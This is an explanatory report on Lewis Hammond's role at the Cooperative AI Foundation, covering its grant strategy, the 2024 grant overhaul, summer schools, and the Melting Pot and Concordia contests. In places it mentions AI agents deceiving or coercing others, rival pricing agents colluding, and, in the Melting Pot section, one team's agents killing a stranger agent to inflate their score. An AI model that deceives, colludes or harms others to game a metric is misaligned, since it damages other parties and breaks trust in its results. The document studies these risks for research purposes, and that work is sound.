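# Lewis Hammond's work at the Cooperative AI Foundation: research strategy, grants and training, 2022 to 2026

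## The foundation Hammond joined and how it chose what to support, 2020 to 2022

Lewis Hammond is a computer scientist and the Research Director of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a British charity that pays for research on how AI systems cooperate with each other and with people. CAIF began in 2021 with a promise of $15 million from one donor. Hammond was its acting executive director, and from 2023 he led it jointly with a managing director. The foundation makes grants, trains young researchers, holds contests and retreats, and tries to interest governments and AI companies in the harms that can arise when many AI agents interact.

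Cooperative AI is the study of how to build AI systems that help people, machines and organisations achieve joint gains. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) defined it more formally in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, improve their joint welfare. They wanted a narrow scope because they feared the term would otherwise come to cover neighbouring ideas such as aligned AI or trustworthy AI.

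### Two good agents and a bad result

Suppose two delivery firms share a loading bay, and each leaves its bookings to an AI agent. Each agent can book just the slots its firm needs, or book extra ones in case a van arrives early. The table shows each firm's illustrative daily gain in hundreds of pounds, with firm A's figure first.

| | B books what it needs | B grabs extra slots |
|---|---|---|
| **A books what it needs** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
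| **A grabs extra slots** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's agent books modestly, A's agent earns its owner 4 by grabbing and 3 by booking modestly. If B's agent grabs, A's agent earns 1 by grabbing and 0 by booking modestly. Grabbing earns more either way, so an agent that serves firm A well will grab. B's agent faces the same payoffs, so both grab and each firm earns 1, when each could have earned 3. Neither agent has malfunctioned or disobeyed, so an engineer who tested either one alone would find no fault.

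Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. According to an abstract in the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar series *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, more such dilemmas can be expected because AI systems will increasingly deal with each other directly, with little chance for a person to step in. Real cases are often messier than the table. In his talk *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes two Amazon sellers who once each asked several million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a book on animal genetics. It was not clear why.

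Dafoe and colleagues sorted the skills that might get agents out of such traps into four groups and illustrated them with examples from traffic. A self-driving car needs *understanding* of others, for example to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. It needs *communication* to warn the cars behind of debris on the road. It needs *commitment* because a driver may let it into the lane only if it can credibly promise to move on. And drivers as a whole may need *institutions*, such as congestion pricing. Dafoe and colleagues also asked researchers to spend more effort on mixed-motive settings like the loading bay, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Much of the existing work concerned teams whose members all want the same thing, where problems of trust and deception hardly come up.

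### The paper, the workshops and the money

Allan Dafoe, who has a background in political science and was then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote the paper with seven co-authors who worked at the AI company DeepMind. A first draft existed by August 2019, and the December 2020 version was for a workshop at NeurIPS, the large machine-learning conference.

Nine people organised that workshop, *Cooperative AI*. Four of them, Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel, also co-wrote the paper. The other five were Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei, Sarit Kraus, Eric Horvitz and Vincent Conitzer. A second workshop followed on 14 December 2021. Its call for papers (Bullard, 2021, *NeurIPS 2021 Workshop*) lists five organisers: Edward Hughes of DeepMind, Natasha Jaques of Google Brain and Berkeley, Jakob Foerster of Oxford, and Noam Brown and Kalesha Bullard of Facebook AI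 Research. Hammond is not listed as an organiser of either workshop, and he did not co-write the paper.

The 2021 programme, set out in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021), had two themes: how to give AI systems reasons to cooperate, and how agents that already have such reasons can coordinate, especially with partners they have never met. CAIF existed by then and was one of the sponsors.

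The founders had announced the foundation in a *Nature* commentary on 4 May 2021. Its early website named the donor as the Center on Emerging Risk Research (also written Center *for* Emerging Risk Research), a Swiss non-profit concerned with the quality of life of future generations, and put the initial commitment at $15 million. The donor is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry. On its *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* page, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) credits Dafoe's paper with bringing the foundation about. An archived foundation page from 2021 lists the prospective board as Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield, Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly. Four of the five had organised the 2020 workshop, which fits GovAI's account.

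The legal steps took longer. CAIF became a company on 30 June 2021, according to Endole's *Cooperative Ai Foundation* entry, and a registered charity on 12 December 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance* entry. It made its first grants between those dates. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2022) reported an average of two employees in the year to June 2022 and three in the following six months. Over those six months it recorded £2.42 million of income and spent £91,509. Most of that income had not yet reached the bank, but CAIF had very few staff for the amount of money it expected to give out.

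Hammond wrote in *Refer the Cooperative AI Foundation's New COO, Receive $5000* that CAIF had its endowment and the support of leading thinkers but was "currently lacking operational capacity". He offered $5,000 to the first person to suggest the candidate who was hired as Chief Operating Officer. Applications closed in July 2022, after an extension.

### Hammond's posts

Hammond took a degree in mathematics and philosophy at Warwick and a master's in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh before starting a doctorate in computer science at Oxford. According to the University of Oxford's *Lewis Hammond* page, his research concerns safety and cooperation in multi-agent systems, where several AI agents, or agents and people, affect one another's results. This was close to the work the foundation was set up to fund. His biography on the Foresight Institute's *Lewis Hammond* page lists him as both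 a doctoral student and CAIF's acting executive director.

Sources disagree about when Hammond held each post. The Org's *Lewis Hammond* profile, a secondary source, lists him as Research Director since January 2022, with the acting directorship as a further role. CAIF's own filings, which are better evidence for the titles, put the acting directorship first. Its accounts to December 2022 list him as Acting Executive Director. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023), the trustees explain that the acting Executive Director "became our Research Director" when they formed a new executive team. Hammond may well have joined in January 2022, but it is uncertain when he became Acting Executive Director.

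Hammond most likely stopped using the acting title in the second half of 2023. The 2022 accounts still give him that title, and the foundation must have finished them after 16 June 2023, because they record the Chief Operating Officer's resignation on that date. In July 2023 he advertised for a Managing Director, again offering a $5,000 reward, in Hammond (2023), *Managing Director at the Cooperative AI Foundation*. D. Norman got the job and started in November. Hammond was still Research Director at the end of 2024 and in 2026, when CAIF announced its first chief executive.

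As acting executive director, Hammond oversaw the foundation's overall strategy and operations, if The Org's summary is right. From late 2023, the Managing Director and the Research Director jointly led the staff. They worked with the board on priorities and budget, oversaw activities, finances and risk, and represented CAIF externally. The trustees kept control of overall strategic direction, the two directors' appointment and pay, the main policies and any spending above £200,000.

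Grants had their own approval process. A Grantmaking Committee, which included outside advisers, made recommendations. The two directors could then decide on grants below £200,000, and the trustees decided on anything larger. A year later the trustees had cut that limit to £50,000, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). Under these rules, Hammond could shape which proposals came forward and help decide on the smaller grants, but he could not give final approval to large ones.

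The board was stable until 2025, when Amodei and Donnelly resigned and Hadfield took over from Dafoe as chair. Audrey Tang and Jesse Clifton joined that spring and summer, and Graepel, one of the 2020 organisers, joined on 2 October, according to OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation* entry.

### What counted as worth funding

The Cooperative AI Foundation's early mission page listed three criteria for choosing work, which the foundation adopted from other philanthropic organisations. *Importance* is whether research is likely to add much to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, meaning the skills needed to promote cooperation among humans, machines or organisations. *Neglectedness* is whether the work would happen anyway. *Tractability* is whether the area lends itself to progress.

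Academics use similar words, but CAIF gave two of them narrower meanings. A theorem that was important in its own field but did little for cooperation between AI systems would not get the highest priority. A problem that several groups are racing to solve attracts ambitious researchers, but CAIF saw the race as a reason to stay out, since somebody would solve the problem without its money. The foundation did leave some room for curiosity and luck.

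CAIF wanted improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or more that would have been unlikely without its support. It used "advanced AI" to mean both the best current systems and those that might exist within that span. These tests are hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without a grant, and few results from 2022 could be judged against a target in the 2030s.

The foundation applied the tests early on in its seminar series, which ran fortnightly in 2022. It asked for talks that would set an agenda by describing work that many researchers could take up and that it could fund, and it paid $5,000 for each accepted proposal (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2022). Applicants had two pages to argue that their direction was tractable, likely to have a large effect and otherwise neglected.

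### Agreements and threats

Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin added a condition to the three tests at a seminar on 10 March 2022. Clifton was then a research analyst at CAIF and a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Martin was a doctoral student at King's College London. In their abstract, in CAIF's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), they observed that skills that help an agent do well among other agents can lower social welfare. For example, an agent that understands others can deceive them. They argued that CAIF should favour skills that robustly raise social welfare over dual-use capabilities, which can serve cooperation or harm. They called this differential progress on cooperative intelligence.

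The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) later adopted differential progress as policy. Its early mission page does not mention the idea, but its later one gives it a section and refers readers to the seminar. The argument is therefore Clifton and Martin's, although Hammond was a senior member of staff when CAIF adopted it.

CAIF's own example is commitment. In the loading bay case, A's agent could publish a rule that it cannot later break. The rule says it will book only what it needs if B does the same, and will grab otherwise. B's agent then gets 3 by matching and 1 by grabbing, so it matches, and each firm gets 3 instead of 1.

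The same agent could instead publish a different binding rule, that A will grab unless B books modestly and pays A 1 a day. Paying leaves B with 2 and refusing leaves it with at most 1, so B pays and A ends up with 4. But if B's agent had already bound itself never to pay anyone, A's agent would carry out the threat and both firms would be back at 1. The ability to make binding commitments can therefore leave everyone worse off, including the side that used it.

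Both rules are promises with a penalty attached. One is a threat because of what it demands, and even that depends on the baseline. B has lost 1 to extortion if the baseline is the fair deal, in which each firm gets 3. But B is still 1 better off than in the original free-for-all, so A's owner could call the payment a hard bargain. Any measure of "harmful" commitment therefore needs a baseline first. Clifton and Martin recognized that their proposal depended on this kind of measurement, and they presented only early-stage work on it.

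Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020 that learning to cooperate can be hard to separate from learning to coerce and compete. *Cooperative AI*, a newcomer's essay, concedes that the capabilities are dangerous but argues that people outside the field are developing them anyway, so the field should study them and steer their development. That is a fair answer to the charge that CAIF makes things worse, but it does not show that steering works. It is also hard to reconcile with CAIF funding work on the raw skills at all, because work that others will do regardless fails the neglectedness test.

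It seems unlikely that the ability to commit to agreements can be separated from the ability to commit to threats. Separating what a system can do from what it tends to do looks more promising, and CAIF's plans for 2024 included testing language models for cooperative "dispositions" as well as capabilities. But the owner of A's agent earns 4 from the threat and 3 from the agreement, so has a reason to prefer an agent that tends to make threats.

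The Cooperative AI Foundation later gave a grant to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to develop practical measures of coercive capabilities. When it announced the grant, the foundation acknowledged that some of these capabilities, such as credible commitment, are also essential to cooperation.

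## The grant programme and its overhaul, 2023 to 2025

CAIF gave its first grants before it had a grant programme. In *Announcements*, an undated early web page, it promised $500,000 to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which Vincent Conitzer was setting up at Carnegie Mellon University to develop game theory for autonomous AI agents. CAIF's donor promised the lab another $3 million. CAIF also promised $200,000 for Christian Schroeder de Witt to join Jakob Foerster's new group at Oxford, the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR), as an early postdoctoral researcher. The group studies agents that must account for, and perhaps influence, how other agents learn. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists the Oxford grant as £166,370.

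CAIF dates both grants to 2021. If Hammond became Research Director in January 2022, as The Org lists, he probably arrived after CAIF decided on them. But the announcement page, which describes the grants as still to come, lists Hammond as the contact for enquiries. He may have started before January 2022, or somebody may have added his name to the page later. CAIF does not credit him with choosing either lab.

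Grants grew quickly once the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had staff. In its 2023 accounts, CAIF recorded £12,750 of grants for the second half of 2022 and £1,811,577 for 2023, well above that year's target of $1.18 million. Stanford received the most, £392,695. Carnegie Mellon's £308,855 was probably part of the FOCAL grant.

### An open call with three winners

CAIF rebuilt how it chose grants in 2023, and at the end of the year it invited proposals from anyone, with four deadlines in 2024. The new Managing Director started only in November, so Hammond was probably responsible for much of this first design.

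CAIF published a strategy in the summer of 2024, months after the call had opened. It argued that universities, AI companies and governments paid too little attention to how AI systems interact. Because the field was so new, CAIF planned to support a broad portfolio of activities, learn what worked and then make "bolder bets on promising solutions". It wanted to control cooperation between AI systems, not simply encourage it, because some cooperation is undesirable, as when rival sellers' pricing agents jointly keep prices high.

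CAIF made the call's scope as inclusive as it could within cooperative AI, but the results were poor. According to its 2024 accounts, CAIF received slightly more than 350 applications and funded three, for a total of £657,000. It asked two more applicants for revisions, which could have added about £170,000. CAIF had the money to fund more, since the three grants used less than half of the year's grant budget and it ended 2024 with £3.96 million in the bank.

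Cecilia Elena Tilli, Associate Director for research and grants at the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), reviewed that first year in *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, dated 6 December 2024. She reported that a large majority of proposals were out of scope and that many of the rest did not match CAIF's priorities. CAIF blamed itself for not explaining clearly what cooperative AI was and which work it wanted most.

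That is probably only part of the explanation. CAIF had just given grants lasting a year or more to several well-known research groups, and there may have been few others ready to do the work. Several applicants whom CAIF rejected but encouraged to reapply did not. A clearer call helps researchers who already have a suitable idea but does not increase the number of such researchers.

### How a proposal reached a decision

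A proposal in 2024 had to pass four groups of people:

1. CAIF staff screened the applications, and technical staff chose which ones deserved an outside opinion.
2. External researchers, most of them volunteers, reviewed the proposals that remained.
3. A committee of advisors, who were senior researchers from outside CAIF, recommended which proposals to fund.
4. The trustees made the final decision on the larger grants.

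Almost from the start, CAIF's technical staff could not handle the volume of applications, so it hired contractors as additional internal reviewers. When advisors were unavailable, other senior researchers took their places. From the third round, after feedback from the trustees, the committee also met before the external reviews and could overrule the staff's choices. Each committee stage added about a week to the process.

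CAIF had wanted advisors to make the recommendations because they had expertise and it did not want a few people to hold all the power. But grantmaking was not the advisors' main job, and their engagement varied. The committee's members also changed from round to round, so they had little chance to learn from earlier decisions, and nobody was directly accountable for the results.

Some of the workload came from CAIF trying to be fair. When reviewers had doubts about a proposal, they passed it on, which created a lot of work on proposals with little chance of funding. CAIF also wrote detailed feedback for many of the applicants it rejected. Applicants often took any feedback as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that CAIF was very unlikely to fund in any form.

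### The redesign

For 2025, CAIF replaced the open scope with eight research areas, and each applicant had to choose at least one. Caltech's notice to its researchers, *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, lists them all. The two high-priority areas were the capabilities and the propensities that matter for cooperation. The other six were incentives for AI agents to cooperate, AI that helps people cooperate, collusion, the monitoring and control of networks of agents, information asymmetries and transparency, and multi-agent security.

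In *Research Grants 2025*, CAIF said it was much less likely to value work on agents that all share one goal, because it believed the most important failures occur between agents with different objectives. It would generally not consider work on aligning one AI system with one person. It also preferred work that could lead to very large-scale benefits over narrow applications such as coordinating self-driving cars.

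Applicants now began with a pre-proposal of up to two pages. CAIF would invite a small number of them to write a full proposal and let them respond to reviewers' comments and revise before the decision. CAIF had not accepted any proposal that year without conditions or revisions, which supported the change. Because the exchange takes time, CAIF cut its rounds from four a year to two.

It added an early-career track for projects of up to £100,000 and 12 months, carried out mainly by one person. For this track, reviewers would also consider how much a grant would help a promising researcher's career. A proposal with an idea slightly too weak for an ordinary grant might therefore be funded if the applicant seemed likely to stay in the field and do good work.

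Staff took over from the advisors in making the final recommendations. Advisors would still look at the shortlist and proposed decisions, and could make separate recommendations to the trustees. CAIF reasoned that staff knew its strategy, saw every round and would be accountable for the results. The change probably gave both Tilli and Hammond more say. The Org describes Hammond as co-leading grantmaking. CAIF does not say which of them proposed the redesign.

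### Rejecting good proposals by mistake

CAIF also decided to reject more proposals early and to give no feedback to applicants who failed at the first stage. It accepted that it would lose some good proposals, even though it could not find enough of them. Tilli argued that CAIF could cut the effort spent on the early stages by about 40% while losing very few good proposals, and then use that time to improve the most promising ones. She also expected reviewers to recognise an exceptional proposal easily.

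This works only if the extra help produces more grants than the harsher screening loses. Suppose a round attracts ten proposals that could become fundable, and three of them do under the old system. Harsher screening wrongly removes two. If the extra help raises the success rate of the other eight from 30% to 50%, CAIF makes four grants, one more than before. At that rate, it could lose four of the ten and still make three grants. But if the help raises the success rate only to 35%, the remaining eight yield 2.8 grants on average, slightly fewer than before.

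The argument therefore depends on how much the help improves proposals. There is some evidence that it does. One of the three winners in 2024 had revised its proposal, and CAIF accepted the other two with conditions based on reviewers' comments. But three cases are few, and the encouraged applicants who never returned are slight evidence against it. The new process should do better with such applicants because they hear from reviewers while their proposals are still being considered.

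The claim that exceptional proposals are easy to spot is weaker, because CAIF cannot see what the rejected projects would have achieved. Newcomers from other disciplines are probably most at risk of having a good idea rejected, since they may describe it in the wrong terms, and without feedback they will not find out what was wrong. CAIF did plan to forgive some flaws at the first stage, such as missing technical detail, and to have advisors check the shortlist. A better test would be to give a random sample of rejected pre-proposals to a second set of reviewers, but CAIF did not announce plans to do this.

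On balance the change was reasonable. CAIF was short of staff time, and fewer than 1% of the 2024 applications had led to a grant by the end of the year.

### Capabilities and propensities

The two priority areas separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) asked for several kinds of work under *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, including definitions of the relevant skills, ways to measure them in leading AI systems, and research on how training produces them and what happens when one agent is much more capable than another. Because many of these skills are dual-use, CAIF preferred measures that distinguish good uses from bad ones. It also invited work on whether it is possible to develop the beneficial skills ahead of the harmful ones, so it had not assumed that its policy of differential progress was feasible.

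Propensities include spite, vengefulness, a desire to influence other agents, and attachment to a particular idea of fairness. Some can help or hurt depending on the setting. An agent that punishes cheats may keep a group honest, but it may also prolong a feud. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) warned against confusing cooperativeness with pure altruism. In the loading bay example, an agent that always books modestly earns its firm nothing when the other agent grabs, so the firm would soon replace it. CAIF wanted agents that reach mutually beneficial results even when others try to exploit them. It also wanted to know whether these tendencies would persist after further training.

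CAIF developed this approach in a November 2025 post, *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. The post proposed testing an agent for the separate traits that make up cooperative behaviour, alongside research on how each trait affects the outcome when agents interact.

### What the grants paid for

Natasha Jaques of the University of Washington and Sergey Levine of Berkeley received $450,000 for 2023 to 2025 to study cooperation and negotiation in large language models. They planned a benchmark in which models converse with people and are measured on negotiation, deception, moral reasoning and the ability to model others. Measuring deception is useful because developers have to detect it before they can defend against it. But it also raises the dual-use problem again, because the same benchmark can help someone train a more deceptive model.

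Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan received $347,424 for 2024 to 2026 for a different approach to measurement. They proposed to score agents in mixed-motive settings by results. A well-meaning agent that is bad at helping would score low, and a creative one that finds a better deal for everybody would score high. Results are what people ultimately care about, but they also depend on who else is present, so an agent may score well because its partners were generous. CAIF's later method of testing separate traits avoids some of that difficulty, although somebody still has to show that the traits lead to good results.

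Max Kleiman-Weiner, also at the University of Washington, received $293,574 for 2024 to 2026 to study how norms of cooperation arise among self-interested AI agents, and what part communication plays. One test environment is the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim), which draws on problems where several users share a limited resource, such as fish in a lake. Each user gains by taking more, but the stock collapses if they all do. CAIF's 2025 post cites a 2024 result by Piatti and colleagues, apparently from GovSim, that agents used resources more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted the same way (a universalisation principle). The result is useful because developers can prompt or train agents to reason this way. It may not have come from the grant, however, since CAIF already named GovSim when it described the project and had listed no outputs from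 the project by December 2024.

Mia Taylor of the Center on Long-Term Risk received £74,344 for 2025 to 2026 to study how AI agents come to have goals about other agents, such as spite. A spiteful agent accepts a loss to make somebody else lose more. Taylor asks whether a model that has seen more examples of behaviour consistent with a goal is more likely to adopt that goal in later reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. If so, developers could reduce the risk by changing the earlier training data, which might be easier than correcting a spiteful model afterwards.

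The first grant in the early-career track, worth 639,830 Swedish kronor (roughly £50,000), went to Sophia Hatz at Uppsala for a project that aims to measure coercive capabilities and model how the risk changes as they grow. CAIF had expected most applicants to be within two or three years of a doctorate but had allowed for exceptions. Hatz was already an associate professor and led a working group on international AI governance.

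The other grants covered a wide range of questions:

| Recipient | Amount | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Halpern, Cornell | $123,682 | How should researchers define intent, including intent that agents share? |
| Wolfram Barfuss, Bonn | €172,000 | When do learning agents start to cooperate although nobody designed them to? |
| Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes, Harvard | $140,000 | Can an agent that commits to a strategy first lead others to cooperate? |
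| Ariel Procaccia, Harvard | $233,264 | How can an AI system serve a group whose members want different things? |
| Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | $500,000 | How do people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another? |
| Eugene Vinitsky, New York University | $150,974 | How can an agent quickly learn the norms of a new team? |
| Finale Doshi-Velez, Harvard | $213,707 | Can AI support negotiators in humanitarian crises? |
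| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 373,000 kronor | What risks do interacting AI agents pose to international peace? |

*Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, a paper from the Bonn project, was forthcoming in *PNAS* by December 2024. The size of the Cornell grant is uncertain. CAIF's 2023 accounts record £194,277, which is exactly twice the amount in the public list at the exchange rate implied by the Stanford grant. The list may show only one of two instalments.

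### Whether the changes worked

The number of grants rose from three in the whole of the 2024 call to up to seven under the new system by late July 2025. That month the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) published five new grants and mentioned four more that it had made that year. Two of the five should not count towards the new system, because Doshi-Velez's grant matches a payment of £169,401 to Harvard in the 2024 accounts and CAIF dates Vinitsky's from 2024.

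The amounts are less impressive. The grants to Taylor, Hatz and the Stockholm institute total roughly £150,000, and CAIF had not yet published the other four amounts. The Stockholm project, a study meant to raise awareness among diplomats, may not have come through the research call at all. CAIF also appears to have held fewer than the two rounds it planned. After October 2025, its home page still listed the January 2025 deadline for research grants under closed applications. The next call for research proposals on its blog came in June 2026, for the $10 million joint fund.

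The early signs are therefore mildly positive for the number of grants and unclear for funding. They are a poor guide to quality. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, cautioned that many funded projects were unfinished and that it was too early to judge their long-term effects.

### Advisors who received grants

Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques all led projects that CAIF funded, and all three appear on its later list of advisors. The grants probably came before the formal roles, because Conitzer's and Foerster's grants date from 2021 and Jaques's from 2023, while CAIF expected to give some researchers official advisory roles only in 2024. But CAIF already had informal advisors, and all three had helped organise the 2020 or 2021 workshops. Akbir Khan, whom CAIF later listed as an affiliate, received £10,000 in 2023 for work on agents that steer how their opponents learn.

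By 2025 CAIF's published rules barred staff and trustees from receiving grants. Advisors, affiliates and contractors could still receive them, with external reviewers playing an important part in assessing their applications. CAIF reported no related-party transactions in 2023 or 2024, but that term mainly covers trustees, senior managers and people or organisations close to them, so it gives little reassurance about advisors. Moving the final recommendations to staff probably helped more, although CAIF gave other reasons for the change. Outsiders cannot easily check how the rules work in practice, because CAIF does not tell applicants who its reviewers are.

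Some overlap was hard to avoid in such a small field. Kleiman-Weiner, for example, also mentored two trainees whom CAIF sponsored for $34,147 on the MATS research programme, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. A ban on grants to advisors would have forced CAIF to give up some of its best-qualified applicants or advisors.

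## Summer schools, contests and fellowships, 2023 to 2026

CAIF had too few good proposals in 2024, partly because there were too few researchers. It had begun trying to train more in 2023 with an annual summer school, and later added a PhD fellowship and an online course. It also backed two contests. Hammond taught in at least three of the four summer schools and co-wrote the main papers on the results of both contests.

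### The summer schools

| Year | Place | Participants | Hammond's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Two sessions |
| 2024 | Santa Cruz, California | Not stated | Not on the advertised list of speakers |
| 2025 | Marlow, England | More than 65 | A talk on doing effective research |
| 2026 | Toronto, Canada | 45 | A talk on research priorities, a session on research methods and a talk at a social event |

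In its 2023 programme, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) scheduled Hammond first on the opening day and last on the closing day, so he probably introduced and closed the teaching. The programme has 2024 dates, apparently by mistake, but it lists the 2023 speakers, including Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques. CAIF has funded all three.

For its first three years, the summer school was a broad introduction to cooperative AI. On its *Summer School 2024* page, the Cooperative AI Foundation promised students and early-career professionals "a firm grounding" in the field, with lectures ranging from basic concepts to current research. On its *Summer School 2025* page, it also invited people from disciplines such as sociology and economics.

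At the summer school in Marlow in July 2025, Conitzer explained how AI agents might cooperate in ways that people cannot, Kate Larson covered when members of a coalition want to leave it, and Audrey Tang discussed online deliberation in Taiwan. Participants also proposed statements about the field and voted on them. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* write-up, they broadly agreed that AI systems should be cautiously cooperative rather than too trusting, but disagreed about whether such systems will need explicit rules for when to cooperate.

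Teams at Marlow also worked on practical challenges. In *Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, Chacon-Chamorro (2025) describes how her group tried to measure an agent's truthfulness from what it leaves out. This was difficult because an agent may omit a fact strategically, for safety or by accident, and the measure has to distinguish between these reasons.

In 2026 CAIF turned the summer school into an advanced programme for people already working in or studying cooperative AI. Applicants had to submit something they had written on the subject, or a closely related one, in the previous two years. On its *Summer School 2026* page, CAIF directed anyone without such work to its online course, which had become the usual first step. Participants spent the second half of the week in Toronto on projects. Cecilia Elena Tilli, by then at Allelo, taught teams to explain how their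 projects would be beneficial. Hammond taught research methods, and the participants then looked for weaknesses in their plans.

The change makes sense if people who can design a good project are scarce, as the 2024 grant round suggested. But it also puts social scientists and specialists in complex systems at a disadvantage, because they are less likely to have written about cooperative AI already. David Norman, the Managing Director, had written after Marlow that the field needed such people. CAIF softened the rule by accepting blog posts and course essays.

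### A bargaining project from Toronto

Matīss Apinis, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Akash Agrawal and Alessandro Veneri won the prize for best project in 2026. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*, they proposed to study whether two agents who bargain once, and lack some information, could reach a *safe Pareto improvement* if what they know were changed. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. It is safe if this holds without anyone having to predict how the agents would otherwise have played.

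Suppose a buyer's agent values some goods at 100. The seller's cost is 10 or 60 with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. The buyer makes one offer, and the seller accepts any price that covers its cost. An offer of 10 succeeds half the time and earns the buyer 45 on average. An offer of 60 always succeeds but earns only 40. The buyer therefore offers 10, and the two miss a trade worth 40 whenever the seller's cost is 60.

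If the seller's agent reveals its cost in a form the buyer can verify, the buyer offers exactly that cost and earns 65 on average. The seller made no profit before and makes none now, so disclosure is a Pareto improvement. But it is not a safe one, because a more cautious buyer would have offered 60 from the start, giving a low-cost seller a profit of 50 that disclosure would eliminate. The team was looking for changes that avoid this problem, and by the end of the week it had a proposal but not yet a result.

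Three of the four winners already held CAIF's PhD fellowship, and so did Claude Formanek, who won the best poster prize. By 2026 the school was partly a meeting place for people CAIF already supported.

### Melting Pot: cooperating with strangers

Melting Pot is a set of simple video-game worlds for testing groups of AI agents. CAIF gave $134,175 to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT for a NeurIPS 2023 contest that used it. Entrants built agents for four of the worlds, mostly with reinforcement learning. In one world, Clean Up, somebody has to clean a river before food will grow, but players earn rewards only by eating the food.

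The Cooperative AI Foundation counts 672 submissions to the Melting Pot contest from 117 teams. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 600 participants in over 100 teams, so one of the two may have confused submissions with participants. Only 73 teams submitted agents in the first phase, and 23 reached the final.

The organisers mixed each team's agents with unfamiliar agents of their own. The team's agents had to keep cooperation going when they were the majority and adapt to the other agents' habits when they were the minority. The final used 51 hidden scenarios, and the organisers ran most submissions 80 times in each.

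A team's score was the average reward of its own agents, scaled so that 1 equalled the score of the best earlier method. Eight of the 23 finalists scored above 1. Trivedi and colleagues saw this as progress towards more cooperative agents, but their analysis gives reason to doubt that.

The scoring caused trouble because it did not count the strangers' rewards. For example, if two of a team's agents and one stranger earn 10 each, and the two then get rid of the stranger and earn 14 each, the team's score rises from 10 to 14 while the total for all three falls from 30 to 28. The organisers' videos show something close to this, with two agents from one team killing the only stranger and then dividing the territory between them. High-scoring teams often left the strangers badly off.

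The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each world instead of training its agents. The rules included a way to tell its own agents from strangers. Trivedi and colleagues had expected learning agents, which they assumed would not exploit that difference, and had not planned for hand-written ones. They concluded that the contest should have ranked teams in each world separately, because the top two did very well in a few worlds and badly in others. They also wanted more than one measure of social welfare.

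A later analysis, *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), supports these doubts. The researchers labelled each scenario with the cooperative skills it required and used a statistical model to infer each entry's skills from its results. Top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that required none of these skills, and some low-scoring entries were better at cooperating. Several of the researchers had also worked on the contest paper, so this is not an independent check, but they had little reason to exaggerate the faults of their own contest.

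The Melting Pot organisers therefore learned more about measuring cooperation than about producing it. The contest was still worth funding, because CAIF wanted reliable measures.

### Concordia: cooperating in words

The 2024 contest used Concordia, software from Google DeepMind, to test language-model agents in situations that unfold in text, a little like a tabletop role-playing game. Each agent describes what it tries to do, and a program called the game master decides what happens and tells the agents what they observe.

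All entrants used the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so a team with more money could not win by using a stronger one. Entrants supplied only the surrounding code, which turned an agent's observations into prompts and could store memories or do calculations.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five settings. In one, workers decide each day whether to strike. If enough do, the boss raises everybody's wages, but anyone who keeps working earns a wage in the meantime. In the others, merchants haggle over fruit, friends choose a pub, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

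The organisers tried to choose situations in which an agent could do well only by finding ways to benefit others too. This was meant to address the gap left by Melting Pot. They again tested agents both as a majority and as a minority, in 14 hidden scenarios. Because raw scores were hard to compare across scenarios, they ranked agents mainly by Elo, a chess rating system based on who beats whom. The best entries then played one another in a final round.

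The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest score possible in each scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational" agent that the organisers used as a baseline. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page had earlier reported that 15 submissions beat the highest baseline. Both figures can be right if most of the 15 were ahead by margins too small to rule out chance, and the lower figure is the better guide to what the entrants achieved.

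Smith and colleagues also estimated which skills made a scenario hard. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower for each of these skills that a scenario called for: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. These estimates are uncertain because, in the published description of the settings, only the reality show is labelled "convention following" and only the pub setting is labelled "coordination", so agents may have struggled with something else about those two settings.

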